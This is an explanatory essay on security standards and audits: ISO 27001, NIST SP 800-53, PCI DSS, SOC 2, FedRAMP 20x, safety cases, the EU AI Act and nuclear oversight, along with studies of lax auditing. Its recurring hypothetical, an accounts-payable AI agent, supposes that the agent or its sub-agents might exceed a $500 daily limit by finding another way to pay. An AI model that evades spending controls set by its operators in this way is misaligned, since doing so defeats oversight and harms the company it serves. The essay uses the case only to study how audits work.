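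An auditor can't easily pass or fail a company against recommendations, especially if the company may choose other safeguards. Part 2 of the standard, published in 1998, solved this problem by specifying a management system that an auditor could assess. Part 2 became ISO/IEC 27001 in 2005.

The main text of ISO 27001 requires a company to assess its security risks, decide how to treat them, check its own work and make improvements. An annex lists 93 controls in the 2022 edition, according to Hicomply's *The History and Evolution of ISO 27001*. The company chooses the controls it needs, compares them with the annex to check that it has not missed any, and writes a "statement of applicability" explaining why it included or excluded each one.

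Formally, ISO 27001 is a management-based standard with a list of controls attached. If a company identifies overspending by its accounts-payable agent as a risk, its managers could install a payment gateway or accept the risk, and the company could be certified either way. An independent certification body checks that the company has followed the standard's process and operates the controls it selected.

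Customers value the certificate because it helps them decide whether to trust a supplier with their information. The original code already had this purpose. Its catalogue entry at Intertek Inform mentions "confidence in interorganizational dealings". BSI's *Celebrating the outreach of information security management standards* presents certification as a way to reassure trading partners, governments and consumers, though BSI sells the standard and so has an interest in promoting it.

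### FISMA and the federal catalogue

In the US, the Federal Information Security Management Act of 2002 (FISMA) made each federal agency responsible for a security programme covering all its information systems, including those that contractors run for it. The law required protection in proportion to the harm that a breach could cause, and it directed NIST to write minimum requirements for systems not used for national security.

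NIST first published its catalogue of controls, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, in 2005. An agency first rates a system as low, moderate or high impact, according to how much damage a failure could do. It then starts from the matching baseline, a preselected set of controls, and adapts it. NIST's guide to the baselines (Ross and Pillitteri) also describes overlays, which adapt a baseline to a particular technology or group of users. NIST has been drafting some overlays for AI.

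*Baseline coverage heat map*, an unofficial tally of the catalogue's fifth revision on cyber.trackr.live, counts 149 controls in the low baseline, 287 in the moderate and 370 in the high. These totals include "enhancements", which strengthen a basic control. For instance, the control for managing user accounts has no enhancements at low impact, six at moderate and eight at high, according to a baseline table in a federal filing on omb.report. One enhancement requires an agency to disable accounts that nobody has used for a set period.

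The catalogue also includes the reference monitor, as control AC-25, with the same three requirements as in 1972. The control is not in any of the baselines, so an agency gets a reference monitor only if it decides to add one.

A companion document, SP 800-53A, tells assessors how to check each control. It gives them three methods:

- Examine: the assessor reads documents, settings and records, such as the list of current accounts and the approvals for them.
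- Interview: the assessor asks people how they do the work, for example who closes an account when an employee leaves.
- Test: the assessor tries something and compares the result with what should happen, perhaps by attempting to log in with a disabled account.

A senior official reads the assessment and decides whether to authorise the system. By authorising it, the official accepts the remaining risk. Unlike an Orange Book rating, the authorisation applies to the system in its actual setting. Each agency also has a yearly independent evaluation, often by its inspector general.

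### PCI DSS and SOC 2

The major payment card companies created the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) in 2004 because thieves who steal card numbers from a shop can use them anywhere. Contracts require businesses that handle card data to follow the standard, and its requirements are unusually specific. For example, a business must install critical security patches within a month and have its internet-facing systems scanned every three months.

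Some requirements in PCI DSS are properties. Under one, a shop must not keep a card's printed security code after the bank has approved the payment, whatever safeguards it uses. Since 2022 the standard has also allowed a "customised approach", in which a business can meet an objective by means other than those the standard lists.

Large merchants usually hire an approved assessor, while many smaller ones assess themselves with a questionnaire. Both processes produce a statement that the merchant met the requirements at the time of the assessment. The card companies benefit from having one set of rules for merchants of every size, and the banks that process the payments can penalise merchants that do not comply.

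SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, leaves much more to the company. Its criteria are broad. One requires, roughly, that a company restrict access to its information well enough to meet its own objectives. The company writes down the controls it uses to meet each criterion. One firm might give its staff hardware keys, and another might rely on passwords and review its access lists every quarter.

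An independent accountant then examines those controls and gives an opinion. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a certain date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly six months or a year, and describes the accountant's tests and any failures. Software companies often commission a SOC 2 report because they can use one document to answer security questions from many customers.

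If the company with the accounts-payable agent listed "a payment gateway enforces a $500 daily limit" among its controls, the accountant would test the limit. If it listed only "a manager reviews payments monthly", the accountant might test only the monthly review.

### Why lists spread

Properties disappeared from standards even though evaluators could check at least one of them, as they did when they gave SCOMP an A1 rating. That property mattered to the armed forces but not to most companies, which have little use for rules about Secret and Top Secret files. A company may be more willing to pay for proof that its agent can't overspend.

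The first practical advantage of lists of controls is that they can cover a whole organisation. A bank that sends its payroll data to a supplier has to worry about the supplier's staff, offices and subcontractors as well as its software. A product certificate doesn't cover an employee who gives away a password over the telephone. GAO similarly noted that certified products still need sound procedures, trained staff and proper installation.

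A statement about controls, such as "Managers review access every quarter," can also remain true when the software changes. Under the Orange Book, a change that could affect the protections required a new evaluation, and the manufacturer of an A1 system had to keep its formal model and specifications up to date while the product was in use. This would be a heavy burden for a company that replaces the model in its AI agent every few months. But a statement about controls remains true through these changes partly because it describes little of how the software behaves.

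People who can check controls are also easier to find. The American Common Criteria scheme lost about ten of its expert reviewers in 2005, and replacements needed one to two years of training. An auditor with more general skills can compare a company's written procedures with its records, although testing a control properly may take technical knowledge.

Finally, a shared list lets a buyer ask every supplier the same questions and compare the answers, though certified firms have still suffered serious breaches. The comparison works best when the requirements are specific, as in PCI DSS. Two suppliers with ISO 27001 certificates may have chosen different scopes and controls, and two SOC 2 reports may describe tests of different safeguards. A buyer who wants to know whether either supplier limits what its agents can spend has to read the details.

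## Why do audits turn into checklist exercises, and how much does it matter?

An audit becomes a checklist exercise when the auditor confirms that every item on a list exists but doesn't check whether the items work. NIST, among others, insists that compliance programmes are not audit checklists. But for *Compliance Cautions* (2020), Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues consulted four experts on American security standards, and all four had seen auditors work through a standard line by line.

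A checklist audit can fail because the list is bad, so that a company with every item in place is still insecure. It can also fail because the checking is bad, so that a company is certified without having the items. A standard that specified properties would help with a bad list, but would not by itself make anyone check more carefully.

### How a property turns into a template

Suppose the company with the accounts-payable agent wants the agent never to pay out more than $500 a day. This is hard to prove to an outsider, so the company points to a control, its payment gateway. The auditor then checks whether the company has a gateway, but nobody has to show that the agent has no other way to pay.

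An auditor with dozens of other controls to check is unlikely to read the gateway's code. The company therefore hands over documents, perhaps a written policy on payment limits and a screenshot of the gateway's settings from 3 March. The screenshot shows what the limit was only on that day, and an engineer may have raised it to $5,000 at the end of the quarter to clear a backlog. The screenshot also doesn't show whether the gateway adds the sub-agents' payments together.

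Many companies need nearly the same policy, so a consultant or software firm can sell a template with blanks for the company's name and the amount. Using a template is honest and saves work, but a manager can fill in the blanks without knowing how the gateway works, and an auditor who has read the same wording many times can approve it without learning this either.

An anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation software, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The whistleblower also alleged that Delve sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without real checks. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* adds an allegation that different customers received identical audit reports. Delve disputes the claims and says the similarities come from standard industry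 templates.

These are allegations, and Delve's explanation is plausible. But if honest reports on different companies look alike because everyone uses the same templates, a customer can't easily tell from a report whether anyone did the work behind it. IANS warns that companies that relied on certificates may bear the legal risk if those certificates turn out to be flawed.

### Who gains from a thorough audit?

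A company usually chooses and pays its own auditor. It wants the certificate because customers ask for it, and sometimes because the penalties for not having it are heavy. Stevens and colleagues mention an energy company that paid a $10 million fine for non-compliance, and an organisation that assigned a tenth of its workforce to compliance alone.

The law can give companies another reason to have the right controls on record. *NIST's Software UnStandards* (Choi, 2025) describes an Ohio law that shields a business from liability for data breaches if it has implemented appropriate controls, such as those in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A company in Ohio therefore benefits from being able to show its controls even if they fail to stop an attack.

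Given these rewards, some organisations do their compliance work just before an audit and then neglect it until the next one, according to Stevens and colleagues. Others have rearranged their networks so that fewer systems fall within the audit's scope. The company with the accounts-payable agent could similarly move the agent to a separate bank account and leave that account out of the audit.

The auditor's incentives are not much better. Let q be the chance that a critical report drives the client to a more lenient competitor, V the future fees that the auditor would lose, and c the cost of the work that the auditor saves by not looking closely. Let p be the chance that someone later exposes a careless report, and L what this would cost the auditor. Ignoring conscience and professional pride, a lenient audit pays when

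qV + c > pL

A lenient security auditor probably has little chance of being found out. An attacker may never find the fault the auditor missed, and if one does, someone still has to show that it was there at the time of the audit. A company that wants only the certificate won't complain about leniency either. A thorough audit would mostly benefit the company's customers, who don't hire the auditor.

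Even a conscientious auditor can miss a lot, because time allows only a sample. Suppose the agent overspent on 3 of the year's 250 working days and the auditor examines 10 days chosen at random. The chance that the sample misses all three is

(240 × 239 × 238) / (250 × 249 × 248) ≈ 0.88

The auditor would find nothing wrong about seven times in eight. If the company picks the ten days, the odds are worse.

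### What happened when Gujarat changed how it paid auditors

Security auditors' mistakes are hard to count because usually nobody knows the true state of the systems they examine. Mistakes in pollution audits are easier to count, since a second team can measure the same chimney. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, used such repeat measurements in a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, India.

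Since 1996 Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, or roughly $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

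The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half of them, chosen at random, moved to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop around for a lenient one. In terms of the inequality, this reduced q.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said. This was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
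- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits and repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. This raised p.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how well their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This raised L.

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also made unannounced visits to plants under the old system. The auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. The auditors' figures also clustered suspiciously below the limit. 73% of them fell between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the engineers' figures. Across all the pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

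The new system reduced these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the new system had simply attracted more honest auditors.

The new system also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, because a bad report exposed them to the regulator's harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

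Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the money mattered, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also warn that the results may not carry over to other industries. Security auditors face the same conflict of interest, although they often have to judge things that are harder to measure again than smoke, such as whether a manager's access reviews are adequate.

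### How six scanners certified an insecure shop

Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an online shop with 35 deliberate security flaws, so they knew what was wrong with it before anyone checked it. They paid for, or took trials of, services that scan shops for compliance with PCI DSS, the payment card standard. Most online merchants never have an on-site audit, so they depend on these scans and on questionnaires they fill in themselves.

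A scanner could detect 29 of the flaws from outside, and the industry's rules require a shop to fix 26 of those before it passes. The researchers fixed only what each service required, repeated the scan until the shop got its certificate, and then counted the remaining flaws. Four of the six services had approval from the card industry's standards council, which supervises a test of each scanner before approving it.

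| Scanning service | Approved by the council? | Flaws detected at first, out of 29 | Flaws left in the certified shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| Scanner 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| Scanners 1 and 4 | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| Scanner 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| Scanner 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

All six certified the shop while it was still sending sensitive information, such as login details, without encryption. None detected that an attacker could type database commands into the login form, a flaw that scores 9.8 out of 10 on a common severity scale. Services had detected some of the remaining flaws but did not require the shop to fix them. Scanners 1 and 4, for example, detected seven of the 18 flaws they left in place.

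A high price didn't guarantee a better scan. Scanner 1 cost $2,995 a year and Scanner 4 cost $495, but Scanner 4 used Scanner 1's system and the two performed identically. A merchant who only wants the certificate has good reason to buy the cheaper one and none to look for a scanner that finds more.

Rahaman and colleagues also ran a limited set of tests on 1,203 real shopping websites and found that 86% had at least one flaw that should have made them fail a scan. Shops that handle card payments have to comply with PCI DSS, but some of these sites may not have passed a scan. The result therefore shows that violations were widespread, but the experiment with the artificial shop is better evidence about the scanners.

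### What can go wrong with perfect compliance

The scanners failed to apply the standard, whereas Stevens and colleagues studied what could go wrong in an organisation that followed every line. Six researchers, averaging 14 years of security experience, divided up three sets of rules: the tax authority's requirements for protecting tax information, PCI DSS, and a standard for the electricity grid. They recorded every passage that could lead to poor security if followed literally and kept only the problems they all agreed on, which left 148.

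Some passages would expose data directly. Others described controls that nobody could enforce, left out steps that a secure process needs, or were so vague that two readers could reasonably do different things. Poorly defined time limits and unclear responsibilities appeared in all three standards. A rule for AI agents with both flaws might be "the organisation promptly revokes an agent's access when it is no longer needed". A company could take "promptly" to mean a minute or a month, and might assume that the agent's vendor would revoke the access.

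The four outside experts examined 49 of the 148 problems. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, thought another 10 plausible and rejected three. These proportions may not hold for the full set, because the researchers gave priority to the most serious problems and each standard had only one or two experts. But the experts' jobs depended on these standards, so they had some reason to play the problems down. The study took place in 2017 and 2018, before PCI DSS allowed its "customised approach".

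A flaw in a widely used standard can persist and affect every organisation that follows it. Stevens and colleagues found no clear process for reporting such flaws to the bodies that write the standards. When they published, their efforts had led to one change in PCI DSS, and other changes were under discussion.

Critics of compliance often cite the American retailer Target, which auditors certified under PCI DSS in September 2013. That November, a breach at the company exposed about 40 million payment cards. Rahaman and colleagues attribute the leak to insecure practices inside Target's network. The standard may have failed to rule out those practices, the auditors may have overlooked them, or the company may have relaxed after the audit. The case shows that even a two-month-old certificate doesn't guarantee security, but it is weak evidence about whether the standard or the audit was at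 fault.

### Do controls prevent breaches at all?

In *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), Angst, Block and colleagues followed more than 5,000 American hospitals from 2005 to 2013. They counted how many security tools each hospital used, such as antivirus software, encryption and fingerprint readers, and matched the counts with 938 data breaches. Overall, hospitals with more tools had slightly more breaches, although the researchers had expected them to have fewer.

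Their explanation is that some hospitals adopt technology symbolically, to look responsible to outsiders, while others make it part of their daily work. A symbolic adopter might install a tool without connecting it to other systems or training anyone to use it. The company with the accounts-payable agent would be a symbolic adopter if it installed a payment gateway but let the agent keep the old password to the bank's website.

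Angst and colleagues used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups by how their breach risk changed over time, because they could not directly observe which hospitals were symbolic adopters. In one group, hospitals with more tools had a rising risk, while in the other, the risk rose from 2005 to 2006 and then stayed roughly level. They labelled the hospitals with rising risk symbolic adopters because these tended to be smaller, older and run for profit, which their theory associated with adopting technology for show.

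This is suggestive, but the label depends heavily on the theory. The theory also predicted that teaching hospitals would be symbolic adopters, and the opposite was true. In the model, the chance of a breach was about 38 percentage points higher among symbolic adopters by 2013. Only 2% of hospitals had a breach that year, so either symbolic adopters were a small minority or the model exaggerated the difference. The researchers also counted a breach at a hospital group against every hospital in it, so the 938 breaches were not all separate incidents.

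More security tools might be associated with more breaches for other reasons. Angst and colleagues suggest that a hospital known to have adopted more security may attract hackers who want to boast of beating it or who infer from its security that it has more data worth stealing. A hospital with better monitoring may also notice breaches that others miss. The researchers tested whether hospitals were buying tools in response to breaches, and accounting for this made little difference to the results.

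The study mostly compares hospitals that had some protection with hospitals that had more, because American law already required a basic level of security. It therefore doesn't show that a hospital would be as safe without any controls. Angst and colleagues regard basic tools as necessary, and give the example of a firewall, which blocks a constant stream of unauthorised attempts to connect.

The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme applies the same reasoning. It certifies organisations against a short list of basic controls meant to stop common attacks. Such a list can be worthwhile even if it does little against a determined attacker.

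The scanning experiment offers some support for this view. To get a certificate from the best scanner, the shop had to fix 22 of its 29 detectable flaws. It was still insecure, but an attacker looking for an easy target would have had fewer ways in. The shop could have passed the worst scanner with 25 of the flaws still in place, so how much a list improves security depends partly on who checks it.

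### Which of these failures would a property standard share?

Some of the failures come from writing the standard as a list of controls. If a standard requires only a payment gateway, a company can comply even when its sub-agents together overspend. If the standard instead limited their total spending to $500 a day, that company would be in breach. Symbolic adoption would also help it less, because installing a tool and not using it doesn't keep spending down.

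The vague wording that Stevens and colleagues found is a drafting fault, and it can occur in either kind of requirement. For example, "The agent never makes excessive payments" is a property, but "excessive" is no clearer than "promptly".

Specifying properties would do little to fix weak checking. Gujarat's pollution limits specified a property: the maximum concentration of each pollutant, whatever equipment a plant used. Auditors still reported false readings just below the limit. The PCI DSS ban on storing card security codes also specifies a property, but an external scan can't detect whether a shop stores them, so for most merchants the only check is their own answer on a questionnaire.

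Specifying properties wouldn't eliminate templates either. A vendor could sell a standard diagram and a few paragraphs explaining why no customer's agent can ever overspend, and an auditor could accept them without examining any customer's system. This could be worse than a template for a control, because a buyer who reads "payments never exceed $500 a day" will reasonably trust the agent more than one who reads "the company has a payment gateway".

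*Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) similarly attributes the problems of compliance programmes both to how people write the standards and to how organisations implement them. In the studies here, the evidence is stronger for weak checking than for badly written standards. Duflo's and Rahaman's teams could compare auditors' or scanners' results with known facts, while the criticism of the standards rests mainly on expert judgement. A new standard for AI agents would therefore probably disappoint if the auditing arrangements stayed the same.

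A well-defined property does make it easier to check the auditor's work. The new system in Gujarat could reward accuracy because two people who measure the same chimney should get similar results, so a large difference suggests that one of them was careless or dishonest. Similarly, two auditors who add up the same complete log of an agent's payments should get exactly the same total for each day. If they are asked whether the company manages its payment risks adequately, they may honestly disagree, and it would be hard to penalise either of them. A precise control, such as a deadline for installing a security patch, also makes the auditor's work easier to check. In both cases, someone else must be able to repeat the check, and the auditor must expect that to happen.

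## How have earlier standards stated an objective and still been audited?

Several existing schemes state an objective, let an organisation choose its own means, and still have someone check the result. They cover card payments, government cloud services, military aircraft, AI products sold in the European Union and American nuclear power stations. They divide the work differently:

| Scheme | Who states the objective | Who chooses the means | Who checks |
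|---|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS customised approach | The card industry's standards council | The business | An assessor whom the business hires |
| FedRAMP 20x | A federal programme office | The cloud provider | Usually an assessor whom the provider hires |
| Safety case for a British military aircraft | The Ministry of Defence | The ministry's project team and its contractors | An independent adviser |
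| EU AI Act | EU legislators | The provider, usually by following a European standard | In most cases, the provider itself |
| Reactor Oversight Process | The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | The power company | The Commission's own inspectors |

### The customised approach to card payments

Since version 4.0, PCI DSS has included an objective with most of its requirements. A business can follow the requirement as written (the defined approach) or meet the objective in another way (the customised approach).

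Requirement 8.2.8 makes users log in again if their session has been idle for more than 15 minutes. The objective beside it is that only the authorised user can use the session. The requirement is a control and the objective is a property, and a business can implement the control without achieving the property. A business with a 15-minute timer complies even though a thief could sit down at an unlocked computer two minutes after its user leaves.

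Suppose the employees of a large retailer share a few terminals and find the timer a nuisance. The retailer gives each employee a badge that locks the terminal when its wearer walks away. To have the badges accepted in place of the timer, the retailer has to follow the steps that the council's Lauren Holloway described to Goodspeed (2022), in *PCI DSS v4.0*:

- It fills in a controls matrix. This document explains what the badges do, where the retailer uses them, who is responsible for them, and how they keep other people out of a session.
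- It carries out a targeted risk analysis to show that the badges protect sessions at least as well as the timer would. The analysis would have to cover an employee who leaves a badge on the desk. The timer would lock that terminal eventually and the badge never would, so the retailer might decide to keep a timer as well.
- It tests the badges, records the results, and describes how it will notice if they stop working.

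Senior managers must approve the analysis, and the retailer must repeat it at least every 12 months, according to the text of the standard on WithPCI, an unofficial website.

The assessor then has to devise the tests, because the standard gives procedures for checking a timer but none for customised controls, since each one is different. For the badges, an assessor might walk away from several terminals and time how long each takes to lock. A more inventive assessor would also leave a badge behind, switch off the badge reader, and try a terminal while a colleague with a badge stands nearby. The badges could pass the first test and fail all the others, so the result depends heavily on who does the testing. The assessor's report has to describe the tests as well as the results, so a reader can at least see which tests were missing.

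The comparison with the timer makes the assessor's job more manageable. No system can guarantee that only the authorised user will ever touch a session, so an assessor who took the objective literally would have to fail everyone. Under the equivalence test, a substitute has to provide at least as much protection as the written control.

An assessor's employee who helped design a customised control may not devise its tests or help assess it, although Goodspeed's interview does not rule out a colleague at the same firm doing so. Holloway also warned that a business that needs an outsider to design its controls may be poorly suited to the approach, because it may struggle to keep them working.

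The approach has limits. The law firm McDermott Will & Emery's *PCI DSS 4.0 Introduces Transformational Change* notes that businesses can't customise the ban on storing card security codes after a payment. The ban is already a property, so there is no separate control to replace. The approach also excludes many small merchants, because businesses that assess themselves can't use it, according to the assessment firm Schellman's *Preparing for the PCI DSS Customized Approach*.

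*PCI DSS 4.0*, by the consultancy GuidePoint Security, points out that the approach means significant extra work for the businesses that can use it and for their assessors. The business and the assessor are supposed to agree that the control meets the objective, and GuidePoint expected "unavoidable differences of opinion", whereas the timer leaves little to disagree about.

### FedRAMP 20x

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) vets cloud services for US government agencies. Under its older process, Rev5, a provider writes a long plan describing how it implements controls from SP 800-53, and an assessor checks them. FedRAMP (2025) called this kind of review "onerous" and "paperwork-based". It announced a replacement, FedRAMP 20x, in March 2025.

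A provider under FedRAMP 20x has to address a set of Key Security Indicators and may choose its own measures for each. Amazon Web Services' *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* counted 63 indicators in a pilot version and described each as a "measurable, concrete security outcome". The final rules have 46, and many don't fit that description. In FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026), more than half require the provider to have something "persistently reviewed", including its own executives' support for security.

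In its indicator on access rights, FedRAMP tells providers to use access measures and keep reviewing them, so that no user or device can reach anything it doesn't need. That aim is a property, but a provider might claim to satisfy the indicator just by reviewing its measures often. The indicator also maps to about 50 controls and enhancements in SP 800-53, so anyone who wants more detail can still consult the old catalogue.

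The bigger difference between 20x and the old process is the evidence required. FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026) separates two checks that a checklist audit tends to merge. If a provider claims that its firewall blocks unwanted traffic, it must show first that the blocking rules are in place (verification) and then that the firewall is actually blocking traffic, for instance with figures on what it has stopped (validation). For any certification above entry level, an independent assessor must check both at least once a year. FedRAMP tells assessors to look at the underlying code where appropriate and not to "simply review documentation or screenshots".

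The provider collects its explanations and the assessor's findings in a security decision record, which replaces the old plan. For mid-level services, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) also requires daily figures for each indicator, going back up to a year where they exist. A provider may have no measure for an indicator if it explains why and describes the resulting risk to customers, so an agency has to read the record before it relies on the certificate.

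FedRAMP also runs a test that needs no assessor. In July 2026 it emailed the security contact of every certified service to see whether anyone would answer. FedRAMP (2026) reported that 652 services responded and 10 did not, even after several reminders, and it began revoking those 10 certifications. A provider with excellent written procedures for answering security emails would still fail this test if it did not reply.

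FedRAMP's (2026) review of the pilot, which ended in March 2026, found that assessors liked working closely with providers but were unsure how deep and how broad their testing should be. It concluded that they needed more guidance. *FedRAMP 20x and the Automation of Arrested Development*, by the assessment firm Coalfire, had objected that the original proposal "requires trust in telemetry over reality", and proposed attacking each system to see whether it survives. Companies like Coalfire can sell such tests, but the objection is reasonable. An automated check that only confirms the gateway's limit is $500 will pass every day, even if the agent has found another way to pay.

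The new scheme, 20x, also keeps an old conflict of interest, because providers still choose their assessors. The news organisation ProPublica found that FedRAMP had used the older process to authorise a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about the service's security. It pointed out that the companies being assessed hire and pay the assessors.

20x was still new in November 2026. FedRAMP had published the final rules in June and started taking applications in August. Its four certification classes run from A, the entry level, to D, for the most sensitive uses. On 2 November, FedRAMP announced the first full Class C certification, for a service from the AI company Perplexity, according to MeriTalk's *Perplexity Earns First Full FedRAMP 20x Class C Certification*. Seven services had Class A certifications and none had Class B or D, according to FedScoop's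 *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*. Another 26 held limited certifications from the pilots, and nearly 100 had started the process.

FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, according to its *What's Changing in 2026*, though existing ones will last until at least the end of 2028. It is too early to tell whether services certified under 20x are more secure.

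### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. It has three parts: a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim. British regulators require safety cases for nuclear sites and offshore oil platforms, and the Ministry of Defence requires them for military equipment.

A similar case for the accounts-payable agent might begin with the claim that the agent never pays out more than $500 a day. The argument would be that every payment goes through the gateway and that the gateway refuses any payment that would take the day's total above $500. To support the first half, the company could list everyone and everything with access to the bank account. To support the second, it could provide the gateway's code and the results of tests with several sub-agents paying at once. Setting the case out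 this way makes gaps easier to see. For example, the first half of the argument has no support if nobody has checked who holds the bank password.

A safety case only helps if someone looks for the gaps in it. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot pipe. The danger had been part of the design for decades, and the aircraft's recently completed safety case should have identified it.

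In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, found that the people involved had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe because it had been flying for more than 30 years. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, prepared the safety case and handed it over with about 40% of the hazards still marked "open" and another 30% "unclassified". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported it without examining it properly, and the ministry's project team accepted it. All three had treated the work as a matter of producing the right documents.

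Haddon-Cave thought this was a wider problem with safety cases, which had become long, technical and remote from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. He recommended keeping the idea but making the documents short and easy to understand, and involving the operators more closely in writing them. He also wanted to call them "risk cases", because people asked to write a safety case tend to set out to show that the system is safe.

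The Nimrod safety case contained an argument, evidence and an independent review, so on paper it had everything a property standard might require. An assessor of an AI agent could make the same mistake by reading a vendor's well-organised argument without ever trying to make the agent overspend.

### How the EU uses standards to define legal requirements

Since the 1980s, EU product laws have often set "essential requirements" that state what a product must achieve, and left the technical detail to standards bodies. The AI Act uses this method for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Article 15 requires them to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must also resist attempts by outsiders to exploit a weakness and change how the systems behave, for example by tampering with training data or giving the model inputs designed to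 cause mistakes.

A company can't easily tell from this text how much security is appropriate, so the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards that supply the detail. Such a standard becomes a harmonised standard when the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a harmonised standard gains a "presumption of conformity", which means that authorities assume its system meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they find evidence that it doesn't. The company may use other methods, but then it has to show that they satisfy the law.

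Most providers of high-risk systems assess themselves and sign a declaration. For certain biometric systems, a provider that hasn't fully applied harmonised standards needs an outside body to assess the system. Following the standard therefore saves money and reduces uncertainty, so most companies will probably do it. In practice, the protection Article 15 provides will depend on what the engineers on the standards committee write. If they write a list of controls, companies will go back to following a list, and those that follow it will be legally presumed to comply.

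The method has also delayed enforcement. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the standards bodies missed the Commission's deadlines. The cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, was still a draft in November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the duties. An amending law took effect in July 2026 and moved the main group of duties to 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products such as machinery to 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Companies could in theory have complied with Article 15 without a standard, but they would have had to guess what evidence would satisfy the authorities.

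Paying suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, so Article 15 probably wouldn't apply to the accounts-payable agent.

### Measuring the performance of nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) used to grade each nuclear plant every year or two on how well its managers ran it. Power companies complained that the grades were subjective. In 2000 the NRC introduced the Reactor Oversight Process, which relies more on measurements. The companies still have to obey detailed rules about equipment, but how closely the NRC watches a plant now depends largely on its performance.

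Each company reports a set of performance indicators every quarter. One is the rate of unplanned shutdowns, which matter because each puts stress on the plant and calls on its safety equipment:

rate = 7,000 × (unplanned shutdowns in the past four quarters) / (hours the reactor ran in those quarters)

The multiplier of 7,000 hours is roughly a year of operation. A rate of up to 3 is "green", above 3 is "white", above 6 is "yellow" and above 25 is "red". A reactor with four unplanned shutdowns in 8,000 hours has a rate of 3.5, so its indicator turns white and the NRC sends extra inspectors. Everyone knows the thresholds in advance, and two people with the same operating records will calculate the same rate.

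The NRC also stations inspectors permanently at each plant to check the companies' figures and examine things that no indicator covers. It rates their findings by their effect on safety, using the same four colours, so a bad finding can bring more scrutiny even when all the indicators are green.

Good scores on a set of indicators provide little evidence about anything the indicators don't measure. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The plant's indicators had been green, but none of them measured corrosion of the lid, and the inspectors had not followed up the signs of a leak.

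Indicators can also discourage people from doing the right thing. The shutdown rate includes shutdowns that operators start by hand, and some people in the industry worried that an operator might hesitate to shut down a reactor because it would hurt the plant's score. A standard that penalised a company for every payment its gateway refused would create a similar problem, because the company could improve its figures by making the gateway less strict.

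### What makes an objective auditable, and what it costs

The schemes that work best give the assessor something definite to compare the system with. PCI DSS prints the control beside the objective, and the NRC sets numerical thresholds. The EU is still waiting for its cybersecurity standard and has postponed enforcement. FedRAMP's indicators are looser, which probably explains why its assessors were unsure how much testing to do. A standard for AI agents could follow PCI DSS by stating the spending limit as the objective and a gateway that totals every payment as the usual way to meet it. A company that preferred a separate bank account that starts each morning with $500 could then argue that the account protects the company at least as well as the gateway would.

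It also helps if someone gathers evidence beyond what the assessed company has prepared. NRC inspectors walk around the plant, and FedRAMP's email test caught ten providers off guard. The Nimrod's reviewers, by contrast, worked from the documents they were given. These cases support the point less strongly than the Gujarat evidence supports the one about auditors' pay, because nobody randomly assigned power stations or aircraft to different schemes.

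All of this is expensive, especially for small firms. Writing an argument and testing an unusual safeguard takes about as much work for ten terminals as for ten thousand, so a small firm pays far more per terminal. It is also less likely to employ anyone who can do the work. Even larger providers have trouble with the paperwork for FedRAMP 20x, which was meant to reduce it. Schellman, an assessment firm, says in *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026) that producing machine-readable documentation is the biggest bottleneck for most providers moving from Rev5.

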